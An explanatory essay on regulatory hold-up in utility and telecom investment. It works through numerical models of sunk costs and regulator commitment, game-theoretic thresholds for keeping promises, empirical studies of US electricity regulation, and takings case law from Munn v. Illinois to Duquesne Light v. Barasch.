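# Regulatory hold-up and commitment in utility and telecom investment

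## Why utility investors need a promise from the state

Public utilities supply electricity, gas, water and telephone service over fixed networks. A utility must spend most of its money before it sells anything, and it cannot get that money back afterwards. A government regulator controls its prices. Once the network is built, the regulator can lower prices below the level that persuaded investors to build it. This is called regulatory hold-up. The company will usually keep supplying the service, because running the network at a poor price is still better than abandoning it. Investors can foresee this, so if nothing stops the government from doing it, they have good reason not to build, and the public goes without a service it would have been willing to pay for.

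An investment is *sunk* when the owner cannot recover the spending by selling the asset or moving it to another use. The cost of digging a trench for a cable, for example, is almost entirely sunk. *Hold-up* means using the fact that an investment is sunk to worsen the terms on which the investor made it. Private firms also do this to one another, as when a supplier builds a plant next door to its only customer and the customer then demands a lower price. A utility is worse off in one respect, because it faces a regulator that sets its price by law.

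### What sets utilities apart

Many industries make large sunk investments without needing special protection. Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, argue that utilities combine such investments with two other features. Economies of scale make one network cheaper than two, so each town has one supplier or very few, and a politician can always call it a monopoly. Nearly everyone also uses the service, so the customers are roughly the same people as the voters. An electricity distributor has all three features. Its cables and poles are worth little elsewhere, a second set of wires would usually be a waste, and most households in the city get a bill.

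Steel has only one of these features. A steel mill is hard to put to another use, but the market has room for many mills, and although everyone consumes steel indirectly, hardly anyone knows what it costs. Forcing its price down would win few votes. (Spiller and Tommasi allow for some developing countries whose protected markets hold only a handful of mills.)

The privatizations around 1990 fit this account. Many developing countries had sold off industrial firms, but few had sold utilities. Spiller (1992), in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, thought most countries lacked protection against *administrative expropriation*, which means taking the value of an asset through prices, duties or permits while leaving ownership in place. He doubted the usual explanations, which were thin local capital markets and foreigners' fear of indebted governments, because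 foreign companies had bought the airline and the telephone network of heavily indebted Argentina, and Chile's private generating companies were investing two billion dollars with little foreign ownership. He based his explanation on close study of three privatizations, so it is an interpretation more than a test.

### How a regulator sets the price

In the United States, state commissions traditionally set electricity distribution prices by adding up costs. Joskow and Schmalensee (2024), in *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.*, write the sum for each year as

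R = O&M + D + (r × RAB) + F

R is the revenue the company may collect. O&M is operating and maintenance costs, such as wages and materials. D is depreciation, the part of the original investment that investors get back that year. RAB is the *rate base*, the value of the assets on which the regulator allows a return, usually their original cost less the depreciation already charged. The allowed rate of return is r, and F covers items such as property taxes. The commission then divides R among customer classes and works out what each will pay.

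If r equals what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk, the payments they receive over the asset's life, discounted at r, add up to exactly what they spent. They get their money back with a normal return and no more. Determining r is difficult because, although the interest rate on the company's bonds is documented, somebody has to estimate the return shareholders require. Rate hearings often turn into disputes over that estimate.

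### A network that costs 1,000

In a simple example, a network costs 1,000 to build and never wears out, so depreciation is zero, and there are no taxes. Investors need a 10% return. Running the network costs 60 a year. If the owner shut the network down, the land, vehicles and copper would sell for 200.

The formula gives revenue of 60 + (10% × 1,000) = 160 a year. That is just enough to make investors willing to build, if they are sure of receiving it.

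Suppose the regulator starts lowering the price once the network is built. The 1,000 has already been spent, so the owner can only choose between running the network and scrapping it. Scrapping brings in 200, which would earn 20 a year at 10% elsewhere. Running the network is therefore better as long as revenue exceeds 80, the sum of the 60 in running costs and the 20 from scrapping. The remaining 80 a year of revenue is the network's *quasi-rent*, which is what an existing asset earns above the minimum needed to keep its owner operating it. The regulator can take practically all of it and the owner will still run the network. At 10%, a permanent 80 a year is worth 800, which equals the cost of building minus the scrap value. *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process* (Blackman and Zeckhauser, 1992) measures what the investor has at risk in this way.

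A government can confiscate a company's investment without announcing it. The regulator can bring revenue down to 80 by cutting r from 10% to 2%, or by counting only 200 of the 1,000 in the rate base. It could also leave revenue at 160 while running costs climb to 140, or make the company hire people it does not need. Spiller and Tommasi mention compulsory investments, purchasing rules and taxes as other ways to do this. Their example is Azurix, which paid almost $440 million in early 1999 for a water concession in the Province of Buenos Aires. By the company's account, the province refused tariff adjustments it had agreed to in writing and failed to build works the service needed. Within about two years, Azurix had decided to return the concession and go to international arbitration.

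Borrowing does not solve the problem, even though lenders have a legal right to repayment. Suppose the company borrows the whole 1,000 at 10% and owes 100 a year in interest. If the regulator cuts revenue to just over 80, the company has about 20 left after running costs, so it defaults and the lenders take the network. Like the old owner, they can sell it for 200 as scrap or earn a little over 20 a year by running it. They keep it running, so customers notice no change, but the lenders now hold an asset worth 200 against a debt of 1,000. As Spiller and Tommasi explain, bankruptcy hands the network to new owners without shutting it down, so the threat of default protects nobody, and lenders who understand this will not finance the sunk part of the investment.

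### Time inconsistency

A regulator can do all this with the best intentions. Suppose that customers value the service at 250 a year. If the regulator promises the company 160 a year and keeps its promise, customers gain 90. Once the network exists, cutting the payment to 80 raises their gain to 170. But if investors expect the cut, they won't fund the network, and customers gain nothing. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, because the promise that is best to make before the investment is no longer best to keep after it. Blackman and Zeckhauser conclude that customers gain from whatever makes the promise harder to break, even when the regulator cares only about their interests.

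Even a regulator who values a dollar equally whether it goes to customers or investors is tempted to cut the price. Serving one more household on an existing network costs very little, and any price above that cost turns away people who would have paid enough to cover it. Investors need a price above that cost to recover the original 1,000, but lowering it helps customers by more than it hurts investors.

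The company is also more firmly committed than the regulator. When construction starts, the company's money is going into the ground, but the regulator has often made no specific promise about prices. Blackman and Zeckhauser observe that even when she has made one, she would lose far less by breaking it than the company would by undoing its investment. Still, other utilities would take note, future investment might dry up, and courts or legislatures might object. Blackman and Zeckhauser judge that the fear of losing future investment was historically the main thing that kept regulators faithful. But breaking the promise also lets the government lower bills before an election. Spiller and Tommasi expect the worst abuses where governments have short horizons, judges rarely review the executive, and the sector needs little new capital. These conditions vary a great deal between countries.

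### What investors do when they doubt the promise

Some investors who doubt the regulator still invest, but many build less and choose places where they can recover their money quickly. Suppose those in the example trust the regulator for five years and expect revenue of 80 a year after that. They have to recover 800 in five years, which at 10% takes about 211 a year on top of the 80. They will want 291 a year, when 160 would have been enough if they had trusted the regulator throughout, and a price that high is hard to defend in public. Argentina raised telephone charges well above international levels before it sold its telephone companies. The government then reneged on the price indexation in the licence, and according to Spiller and Tommasi the companies stayed profitable only because prices had started so high.

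Investors can also protect themselves by choosing equipment they can move or resell. Suppose a version of the network costs 1,200 but has a resale value of 900. It needs 180 a year, so customers pay more for the same service. But its owner would shut down at anything below 150, so the regulator can take only 30 a year. Spiller and Tommasi see this preference in Eastern Europe, where private telephone operators built mobile networks before fixed lines, even though mobile service then cost more in the long run and was in some ways worse. Customers carried part of the sunk cost because they bought the handsets. Operators probably also chose mobile partly because it was faster to build. Elsewhere, customers have paid for the network outright. A water cooperative in Santa Cruz, Bolivia, for example, asks them to commit finance before it expands.

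Companies also spend less on maintenance, because the cost of repairing a buried pipe is as sunk as the cost of laying it. Service gets worse while prices stay high, and voters see no reason to support prices that cover costs. At that point the state may end up owning the network because no one else will invest in it. But politicians are still tempted to hold down a public company's prices to win votes, and if they do, its network will decay in the same way.

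The loss is hard to measure because nobody keeps records of lines that companies never built. Claire Lim and Ali Yurukoglu estimated it for American electricity distribution, in a study they summarize in *Infrastructure investment and regulation* (Microeconomic Insights). Using data from 1990 to 2011, they fitted a model in which companies look ahead and regulators want low prices but cannot bind themselves. When they simulated regulators who could commit fully, the value of the utilities' capital rose by about 60% and outages fell by 18%. Those numbers depend heavily on the model, but a simpler pattern in the data is consistent with them. Commissions with a larger share of Republican members tend to grant higher returns, and utilities under them invest more and have fewer outages. If the estimate is roughly right, hold-up causes large losses even in a country with strong courts and a century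 of regulatory experience.

### Regulation as a long-term contract

In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz asked why utilities needed regulators when a city could auction the right to serve it to whichever company offered the lowest price. Two replies, Goldberg (1976) in *Regulation and Administered Contracts* and Williamson (1976) in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, have shaped how economists think about utilities ever since. Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, set out their shared reasoning. An auction on price works when price is all the buyer cares about, but a city also cares about quality and reliability. The winner has to sink a great deal of money, so it needs a contract long enough to earn the money back. Over twenty or thirty years, costs, demand and technology will change in ways that nobody can specify in advance. The contract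 therefore has to leave gaps and include ways to fill them, such as price adjustments, audits and a procedure for disputes, which together amount to something very like a regulator. Goldberg wrote that the problems are "intrinsic to the service, not to the act of regulation itself".

On this view, a regulator administers a long-term, incomplete contract between investors and the public, an idea similar to the American "regulatory compact". The economist A. C. Pigou anticipated part of this view in 1932, when he warned that a state free to revise the terms would scare off investment. For most of the nineteenth century, American cities bought gas, water and tram services through franchises that typically ran for 20 to 30 years. George Priest's history of the period describes the cities struggling to adapt and enforce the terms. They moved to looser agreements run by council committees, and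 state commissions followed in the early 1900s. Mahoney's *Evolution of the Regulatory Contract* adopts Priest's description of regulation as frequent adjustment within a long-term framework.

Williamson's own evidence was a cable television franchise that Oakland, California, put out to bid in 1970. The city chose the bidder with the lowest monthly fee for basic service, then argued with it over price, quality and timing. The city had the right to take over the company's assets and transfer them to another operator, but could not or would not use that right. Later evidence is more favorable to auctions. Robin Prager studied 92 Massachusetts towns and judged their experience "quite favorable", and *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* describes a thirty-year London Underground contract that had none of Oakland's problems. Crocker and Masten object that such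 studies rarely compare an auction with what a regulator would have done in the same place, which was the question Goldberg and Williamson had raised. That seems right, and it leaves the choice between auctions and regulation open for simple services. The case for continuous oversight is stronger for a power grid, where the investment lasts for decades.

### When the company exploits the regulator

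In Oakland the company had the upper hand, and regulators spend most of their time on problems of that kind. A utility knows its own costs better than any commission can, and if the commission passes a cost through to customers, managers have little reason to keep it down. American utilities lose about 7% of the electricity they buy as it travels through their wires, and Lim and Yurukoglu link part of this waste to the passing through of costs. Losses are larger under Republican-leaning commissions, which also encourage investment. The allowed return on capital can also give utilities a reason to overbuild. If a regulator allows 12% when investors need only 10%, every extra 100 of rate base earns the company a surplus of 2 a year, whether or not customers need the equipment. Joskow and Schmalensee report that studies disagree on how much utilities overbuild for this reason.

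Companies may also win over the regulator, which economists call capture. Blackman and Zeckhauser cite a count of 142 people who had left federal regulatory commissions by 1977 for reasons other than retirement or death. Of these, 72 took jobs in the industry they had regulated. The prospect of such a job gives a commissioner a reason to stay on good terms with the industry, though a job offer does not prove that she did it a favour.

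Spiller and Tommasi argue that regulatory agencies grew out of the need to restrain governments rather than companies, since general competition law could deal with monopoly pricing. Joskow and Schmalensee count both controlling monopoly and protecting investors among the goals of regulation. Their position is easier to defend, because a promise to reimburse every cost would prevent hold-up but encourage companies to inflate their costs. Regulatory capture gives investors little lasting safety, since a company that owes its good prices to friends in office can lose those prices at the next election. One study that Spiller and Tommasi cite found that in the Philippines, utility shareholders' willingness to invest depended on whether they were aligned with the government of the day.

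## When repeated dealings keep a regulator to its word

A regulator who lowers the price after investors have built a network helps customers right away, but she may need those investors again. Blackmon and Zeckhauser thought that this need was the main thing that had kept regulators honest. Game theory can show when the need is strong enough to keep a regulator to her word.

### A single investment

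In the earlier network example, investors need revenue of 160 a year, and the owner will keep the network running for anything above 80. Here we assume that customers value the service at 180 a year instead of 250, which makes the regulator's choice harder.

In this game, the investor first decides whether to build. The regulator, who cares only about customers, then sets revenue at either 160 or just over 80 a year. If the investor doesn't build, nobody gains anything. If it builds and receives 160, it earns a normal return and customers gain 20 a year. If it receives 80, customers gain 100 a year and the investor falls 80 a year short of what it needed.

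Game theorists solve a game like this from the last move backwards. Once the network exists, the regulator compares 100 with 20 and cuts the price. The investor foresees this, so it does not build. Even a sincere promise of 160 does not change the payoffs the regulator will face later. The investor loses little, because it can earn the same return elsewhere. Customers lose the 20 a year, so they bear nearly all the cost of the regulator's inability to bind herself.

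Reputation can only work if there is always some chance of another round. Suppose everyone knows that a city will need exactly five networks. Once the fifth is built, the regulator has no later investor to attract, so she will cut the price. Investors foresee this, and nobody builds it. Keeping her word on the fourth network then gains her nothing, so nobody builds that one either, and the same reasoning rules out the first three.

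### How patient the regulator has to be

Suppose there is no known last round. Each network lasts T periods, and investors need 160 in each period to recover the cost of building it. They build as long as the regulator has always paid 160, and they never build again once she has paid less. The regulator weights the next period by δ relative to this one, so with δ = 0.95 she values 100 next period as much as 95 now.

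If she breaks the promise, customers gain an extra G = 160 − 80 = 80 in each of the T periods that the network has left. Then the network wears out and nobody replaces it, which costs customers V = 180 − 160 = 20 in every period from then on. Seen from the moment of the decision, the two sides are

gain = G(1 + δ + … + δ^(T−1)) = G(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ)

loss = V(δ^T + δ^(T+1) + …) = Vδ^T/(1 − δ)

The promise holds if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Cancelling the (1 − δ) leaves Vδ^T ≥ G(1 − δ^T), or

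δ^T ≥ G/(G + V)

In the example, the right-hand side is 80/100 = 0.80. If the network lasts one period, δ must therefore be at least 0.80. If it lasts three periods, δ³ must be at least 0.80, so δ must be at least about 0.93. Durable assets make promises harder to keep because the regulator enjoys the low price for longer and the punishment starts later.

| Life of the network (periods) | Lowest δ at which the promise holds | The same figure as an interest rate per period |
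|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 2.3% |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.7% |

So far δ has measured only impatience, but politicians also lose office. A government with δ = 0.95 that was certain to stay in power would keep its promise in both the one-period and the three-period case. If it instead has a 0.8 chance of surviving each period and does not care what happens after it leaves, its effective δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and it breaks the promise in both cases. It would need about a 98% chance of surviving each period to keep its promise in the three-period case. A party that expects to return to power would have a somewhat higher effective δ, since it would bear some of the later damage.

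G + V is always 100 here, the gap between the 180 that customers would pay and the 80 that the owner would accept once the network is up. The threshold is the share of that gap which the regulator has promised to the investor, so the promise is easier to keep when customers value the service more. If they value it at 250, the share is 80/170, or 0.47, and even the government with an effective δ of 0.76 will honour a one-period promise, though it just fails on the three-period one, where it would need 0.78. A country that investors distrust has to promise them more, which makes the promise harder to keep. If nervous investors ask for 170 instead of 160, G rises to 90, V falls to 10 and the threshold goes from 0.80 to 0.90.

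### Old networks and long memories

*Trigger Price Regulation* (Salant and Woroch, 1992) studies a richer version of the game, in which the regulator repeatedly sets a price ceiling and the firm repeatedly chooses how much to invest. If behaviour becomes inefficient, the regulator lowers the price to operating cost and the firm cuts back its investment. Unlike in the simple game, the threat restrains the firm as well as the regulator, because a firm that accepts a good price and then neglects the network can lose that price.

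Each side would carry out the threat without a law forcing it to. Once the firm has stopped investing, the regulator gains nothing by paying it more than its running costs, and while she pays only running costs, the firm has no reason to invest. Salant and Woroch find that the regulator and the firm can get close to what an ideal planner would choose if interest rates are low enough and capital depreciates fast enough. In the formula above, these conditions mean a high δ and a low T.

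A real network rarely wears out all at once, which helps a good deal in keeping the regulator to her promise. Suppose a network consists of thirty equal parts, each part lasts thirty years, and one needs replacing every year. If the regulator breaks her promise, she keeps most of her gain for a while, but the service starts to shrink the next year. The left-hand side of the condition is then the average of δ^t over the remaining lives of the parts, from one year to thirty. With δ = 0.95, that average is about 0.50, just above the 0.47 needed when customers value the service at 250. If the company had built the whole network in a single year, the figure would be 0.95^30, or 0.21, which is too low for the promise to hold. On this account, investors run the greatest risk when a country builds a great deal at once and then needs little more for decades.

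These examples assume that investors never return after a breach, which is a strong assumption. After a few years without investment, both sides would be better off starting again, and a new government can blame the breach on the old one. In the earlier example, customers value the service at 180 and the regulator has δ = 0.95. If the network lasts one period, the threat still deters a breach as long as the city would then go without a network for at least five periods. If the network lasts three periods, the city would have to go without one for at least 22. It is hard to imagine investors holding out that long, through several changes of government.

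The theory also leaves open whether trust will develop. However patient the regulator is, there is still an equilibrium in which nobody builds because investors expect a price cut, and the regulator would indeed cut prices if anybody built. Patience makes a good outcome possible, but investors also need a reason to expect it, such as a record of fair treatment or a law.

### Why a fair regulator may sometimes pay less

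Demand in the examples so far never changes. In practice, a company may build for growth that does not come, and the regulator then has to ask customers to pay for capacity they are not using. In *Regulation Games*, Gilbert and Newbery modelled a utility whose demand varies randomly. They found rate-of-return policies that produce efficient investment, give investors no more than a normal profit on average, and are kept by the regulator even though it can break them at any time. But these policies have to under-reward capital in some circumstances.

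Suppose, for example, that demand is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that investors need an average of 80 a year above the minimum that keeps the owner operating. When demand is strong, the city will soon need new capacity, so losing investors' trust would cost customers the equivalent of 120 today. When demand is weak, the city needs nothing new for a while, and losing their trust would cost only 60. If the regulator has promised 80 every year, she will break the promise in the first weak year, because doing so saves customers 80 and costs them 60. If she has promised 105 in strong years and 55 in weak ones, she has no reason to break the promise in either, and investors still receive an average of 80.

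So a *disallowance*, where the regulator refuses to let the company recover a cost through its prices, can be part of a bargain that both sides are keeping. Investors accept it because they earn more in good years. This works only if they can tell whether demand is weak. A regulator who could declare a slump at will would pay 55 every year, and investors would never receive the 105. Investors also have to remember the bargain when times are good, and so do voters, who may see a return above the normal rate as a scandal.

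In the same paper, Gilbert and Newbery find that a carefully designed price schedule could improve on these results, but it would cost customers more and require payments that vary with demand.

*The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1994) compares ordinary rate-of-return regulation with a version in which the regulator has a constitutional commitment to pay an adequate return on capital that the company invested prudently. Both versions can lead to efficient investment, but the commitment makes it possible under a wider range of conditions. The paper uses a demanding standard, the *subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium*, in which each side does the best it can given the other's strategy at every point in the game, including after a breach. Under the paper's assumptions, rate-of-return regulation also does better by this standard than regulation that fixes prices.

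The threshold formula shows roughly how law can help reputation. Suppose courts are slow and imperfect but always secure the investor at least 50 of its 80. The regulator can then take at most 30, so the threshold falls from 80/100 to 30/50, or 0.60. The government with an effective δ of 0.76, which would have broken its promise on a one-period network, now keeps it. The punishment is as strong as before, because investors who need 80 will not build for 50. A court can therefore be useful without guaranteeing the full return, provided it reduces the gain from breaking the promise enough for the regulator's concern about future investment to outweigh it. This court would not be enough for the three-period network, where δ would have to be at least 0.84.

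### When reputation fails

If a city needs no more investment, V is zero and the threshold is 1, which no regulator who discounts the future at all can reach. This can happen soon after a country finishes electrifying, or when a new technology is about to replace the old network. The owner may still get fair treatment, but that will depend on the law or on the government's wish to keep investors in other industries happy.

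Falling demand has a similar effect more gradually. If the value of future networks to customers shrinks by 20% a period, then for a one-period network this weakens the promise exactly as much as a 20% chance of losing office. A government with δ = 0.95 behaves as though δ were 0.76. Demand growth makes promises easier to keep for the same reason, so a regulator's good record during decades of growth may be a poor guide to how she will behave afterwards.

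A regulator who usually keeps her word may also break it when the gain is unusually large. With δ = 0.95, V = 20 and a one-period network, losing investors' trust for ever costs customers the equivalent of 380 today. The regulator will keep turning down a gain of 80, but she will take 400 if a budget crisis or a sudden jump in the asset's value makes it available. Investors could not have predicted this from her long record of restraint, because she had never before had enough to gain from breaking her word.

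Short horizons are probably the most common of these problems. After American regulators refused to let utilities recover about $19 billion spent on nuclear plants, utilities canceled many of the plants they had planned (Guthrie 2005, *Regulating Infrastructure*). Demand had also grown more slowly than forecasters expected, so the lost money may not have been the only cause. But even if it was, the public would have felt the effects of any missing power stations years later, when many of the responsible officials had probably left.

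### Measuring the missing commitment

The state commissioners who regulate American electricity distribution typically serve terms of about four years. If a commissioner has a one in four chance of leaving each year and cares only about her time in office, this short horizon lowers δ from 0.95 to 0.71. The average for the network with thirty parts then drops from 0.50 to 0.08, far below the level needed to sustain the promise. Yet American utilities keep building, so either commissioners care about what happens after they leave, or courts and other institutions are largely what hold regulators to their promises.

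In *Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation*, Lim and Yurukoglu (2018) tried to measure how much commitment is still missing. They relied partly on changes in who sits on the commissions. In Michigan, for example, the Republican share of commissioners fell steeply between 2002 and 2010 under a Democratic governor, then began to rise under a Republican one. Such changes let researchers compare how the same state treats its utilities under different regulators.

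In Lim and Yurukoglu's model, no regulator can commit to future prices, but conservative regulators care less than liberal ones about keeping prices low. They chose the model's parameters to match its predictions to the data as closely as possible, including the average level of investment. To judge whether investment was too low, they estimated from past data how much capital it takes to reduce outages, and compared this cost with what businesses said in surveys that outages cost them. This is more convincing than comparing outages across countries. The average American customer loses power for around 145 minutes a year, much longer than in most of Europe, but American weather and terrain are different too.

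In their simulations, full commitment raised utility capital by about 60% and reduced outages by 18%. According to their summary for Microeconomic Insights, putting the most conservative regulators in charge everywhere would achieve roughly half as much without any new commitment device. A regulator who worries less about high prices is less tempted to cut them, which is also one argument for giving the decision to someone whose preferences differ from the government's.

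But utilities under such regulators also waste more electricity. In another simulation, Lim and Yurukoglu had regulators set the pass-through of electricity costs to eliminate this waste. The companies had to work harder, but customers gained more than the companies lost. So a sympathetic regulator is a poor substitute for a credible one. Ideally a commission would reliably pay for past investment and be strict about current costs, but changing its party balance tends to improve one of these while worsening the other.

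In 2011 Illinois tried legislation. Its Energy Infrastructure Modernization Act authorized Commonwealth Edison, which distributes electricity around Chicago, to invest $2.6 billion without going through the standard rate-setting process, partly to cut outages by 20%. Investment by Illinois utilities then rose relative to that of neighbouring utilities. This is consistent with doubts about future prices having held investment back, but a law that approves billions of dollars of spending might well raise investment even where companies trusted the regulator completely.

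There is also evidence that American regulators are too generous. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026), in *Rate of return regulation revisited*, used a large database of rate cases and found that the returns regulators allow shareholders were significantly higher than several estimates of the cost of capital. They estimated that the excess costs customers an average of $7 billion a year, and found that one extra percentage point of return is associated with 2% to 4% more capital.

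Some of the premium in returns may compensate investors for the risk of a later cut. But Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also found that utilities choose when to open new rate cases, so allowed returns rise quickly when capital becomes more expensive and fall slowly when it becomes cheaper. That looks more like skilful bargaining than compensation for risk. This finding is consistent with Lim and Yurukoglu, because customers can overpay for each dollar of capital and still have too few of the wires and poles that would prevent outages. However, relying on higher returns to fix underinvestment is risky, because part of the extra money may not improve reliability.

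## Fair-return rules and disallowed costs in the United States

American utility investors can go to court if a regulator sets the utility's prices too low. The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Fourteenth extends this rule to the states. Courts treat a low enough price as a taking. Their standard for how low is too low has changed several times since the 1870s, and each change shifted some of the risk of a bad investment between customers and investors.

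### The regulatory compact

The *regulatory compact* is the supposed bargain in which a utility accepts a duty to serve and controlled prices in return for a chance to recover prudent costs with a fair return. Statutes set out the duty explicitly. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a Pennsylvania law that requires every utility to provide adequate, safe and reasonably continuous service, so a company there cannot stop service because it objects to the price. The utility's claim to a return is less clearly defined. Sidak and Spulber (1996), in the *New York University Law Review*, argue that investors accept "incumbent burdens" in exchange for a regulated return, and that this exchange is a contract the state can breach.

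Whether they are right affects how much investors can sue for. In the earlier network example, investors need revenue of 160 a year. If the state has contracted to pay 160, they can sue for 160. If only the Constitution protects them, they can sue for whatever minimum the courts recognize, which might be 150 or 130. The cases from *Munn* to *Duquesne* are about that minimum.

### From Munn to Hope

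In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the owners of a Chicago grain warehouse challenged a state law that capped their charges. The Supreme Court upheld the cap, ruling that a business "affected with a public interest" had to accept public control of its prices and that owners who thought a cap too low should turn to the voters. After *Munn*, investors had almost no legal claim against a low price set by a legislature, which left them exposed to hold-up because the voters were often also the customers.

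By the end of the century the Court had changed its position. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), a case about railroad rates in Nebraska, it held that a company could claim a fair return on the fair value of the property it used for the public, meaning what the property was worth at the time of the hearing. If the network that cost 1,000 would now cost 1,500 to replace, the owner could claim 150 a year at 10%, on top of its running costs of 60. If the replacement cost fell to 700, it could claim only 70. Investors could not demand their money back just because they had spent it, and a plant that the company canceled before it served anyone added nothing to fair value.

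This rule was hard to apply. Power plants rarely changed hands, so they had no market price. A regulator could not work out their value from their earnings either, because she was trying to set those earnings. Justice Louis Brandeis complained in 1923 that hearings usually turned into arguments about what it would cost to rebuild the assets. He proposed that the law protect the money investors had prudently put in and allow them a standard return on it. Investors would bear less risk but would not gain when prices rose.

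Also in 1923, *Bluefield Water Works v. Public Service Commission of West Virginia* held that a utility could claim the rate of return investors were earning at the same time, in the same part of the country, on businesses with similar risks, but not the profits of a successful speculation.

The Court stopped requiring fair value in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), holding that the method did not matter as long as the total effect of a rate order was reasonable. An order would stand if it let the company operate successfully, stay financially sound, attract capital and compensate investors for their risk. Investors were still entitled to a return in line with those on investments of similar risk, but they could no longer insist that assets be valued at current replacement cost, or overturn an order by finding a mistake in one step of the calculation. According to Kolbe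 and Tye (1991) in *The Duquesne Opinion*, the rate base then became a largely known quantity, the prudent original cost less depreciation, and hearings concentrated on the rate of return.

### Three tests for what goes into the rate base

A regulator still has to decide which spending customers should pay for. Under the *prudence* test, she asks whether each decision was reasonable given what managers could have known when they made it. Under the *used and useful* test, she asks whether the plant is serving customers now. Under an *economic-value* test, she asks what the same service would cost from another source.

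Suppose a company spends 1,000 on a power station and wastes 100 of it through poor supervision. When the station opens, demand is lower than anyone expected, and customers need only four-fifths of its capacity. At the prices at which other producers could supply electricity today, the station would be worth 700.

| Test | What the company recovers | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Prudence | 900 | Investors pay for the managers' mistakes |
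| Used and useful | 800 | Investors pay for the unused fifth of the plant |
| Economic value | 700 | Investors pay for the whole gap between cost and value |

These tests expose investors to very different risks. Under *Smyth v. Ames*, if electricity became scarce and the station's value rose to 1,300, the company could have claimed a return on 1,300. But a regulator who applies the economic-value test only to bad investments will still allow a return on only 1,000. The prudence test looks safest for investors, but it depends on the regulator not judging past decisions with hindsight. Kolbe and Tye report that when costs soared in the 1970s and 1980s, regulators interpreted prudence to mean that investors and customers should share the losses from an economic disaster.

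When a prudent investment never ended up serving customers, Pennsylvania compromised by letting the company recover the cost over several years but earn no return in the meantime. The state's commission treated the contaminated reactor at Three Mile Island this way. If a company recovers 100 in ten yearly payments of 10 and its investors require a 10% return, the payments are worth about 61 at the start, so investors would lose nearly two-fifths of their money even under this milder rule.

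### Duquesne Light v. Barasch

In 1967 Duquesne Light and four other utilities agreed to build seven nuclear units. They canceled four in 1980, after the oil embargo and the accident at Three Mile Island had changed the outlook for electricity demand and nuclear power. By then Duquesne had spent about $35 million on those four. Pennsylvania's commission found that the companies had acted prudently at every stage, and in January 1983 it let Duquesne recover $3.5 million a year for ten years. But a few weeks earlier the state legislature had passed a law that barred electric utilities from charging for a facility until it was used and useful, and the law applied to pending cases. The state's supreme court held that the law ruled out any recovery.

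The U.S. Supreme Court followed *Hope*, looked at the rate order as a whole, and decided that this was not a taking. Duquesne was still allowed to earn 16.14% on shareholders' money and 11.64% overall, on a rate base of nearly $1.8 billion. The canceled plants equaled about 1.9% of that base, and losing the yearly payment cut revenue by about 0.4%. The commission could lawfully have produced the same revenue by allowing the cost and setting a lower return. Nobody had argued that the company would struggle to raise money.

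After *Duquesne*, investors could not claim repayment of a particular investment just because it had been prudent, but they could still claim that the rate order as a whole compensated them too little for the risks they faced. The Court also warned that a state would raise "serious constitutional questions" if it arbitrarily switched rate-setting methods so that investors bore the losses on bad investments but never enjoyed the gains on good ones. Justice Antonin Scalia and two colleagues wrote separately that judges might have to count all prudent investment when deciding whether the overall result was confiscatory.

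The warning nearly describes what Pennsylvania had done. The legislature changed the rule after it knew which plants had failed, then changed it back in 1985, too late to help Duquesne. The small amounts involved persuaded the Court, but Kolbe and Tye objected to how it had measured them. The 0.4% figure compares one of ten payments with a year's revenue, most of which covers expenses such as fuel and wages, so even a large loss can look small. A legislature could also impose a small loss every few years, and investors would have to expect it.

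Others thought the Court had given investors too much. Copeland and Nixon (1991), in *Economic Due Process For Public Utilities*, feared that it was moving back towards the approach used before *Hope*, when judges second-guessed regulators on economic questions. Nixon had been special counsel to the Arkansas commission for most of the 1980s. Both complaints have some basis, because the opinion lets states choose almost any method but leaves judges to decide, case by case, when the risk has become too large for the return.

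Courts have also had trouble applying *Hope* to newer kinds of regulation. Under a price cap, the regulator fixes prices for some years and lets the company keep what it saves. If a network owner cuts its running costs from 60 to 40, and the regulator then breaks this commitment by lowering revenue from 160 to 140, the owner loses the entire gain from cutting costs. But it still earns 10% on its investment of 1,000, so it has no obvious claim under *Hope*. *Regulatory Takings Without Confiscatory Returns*, published in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Bulletin, attributes this problem to a legal test based on earnings, when price caps are useful because they separate revenue from cost.

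### Why an allowed return of 10% can pay less than 10%

The Court presumed that Pennsylvania had raised Duquesne's allowed return to make up for the risk of losing money on canceled plants. Kolbe and Tye doubted that it had. They argued that if a regulator allows exactly the return investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk, a plant is worth what it cost when it enters the rate base in full, and less when part of the cost is disallowed. Since the plant is never worth more than it cost, investors lose on average.

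Kolbe and Tye compare a cap on shareholders' returns with a cap on the interest from a risky bond. Suppose a company promises lenders 13.5%, but there is a 27% chance that it will pay less. Lenders may accept an average return of only 11.3% because they get 13.5% when the company pays in full. Capping the interest at 11.3% would push their average return below that, since the company might still pay less. Similarly, if a regulator caps shareholders' return at the average they require, and they still risk earning less, their average return will fall short of what they require.

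For a single year, Kolbe and Tye set the return investors need equal to a weighted average of the two outcomes:

1 + c = (1 − p)(1 + a) + p(1 + d)

Suppose a utility's cost of capital is 10% and there is a 20% chance that the regulator disallows a quarter of its investment during the year, while the other three-quarters still earn the allowed return. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5% of the investment, which leaves 95% on average. With an allowed return of 10%, investors can expect a return of 1.10 × 0.95 − 1, or 4.5%. For them to expect 10%, the regulator has to allow 1.10/0.95 − 1, or about 15.8%.

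| If the disallowance happens (20% chance) | Expected return when the regulator allows 10% | Allowed return needed for an expected 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Investors get all their money back, but no return | 8% | 12.5% |
| They lose a quarter, and the rest earns the allowed return | 4.5% | 15.8% |
| They lose everything | −12% | 37.5% |

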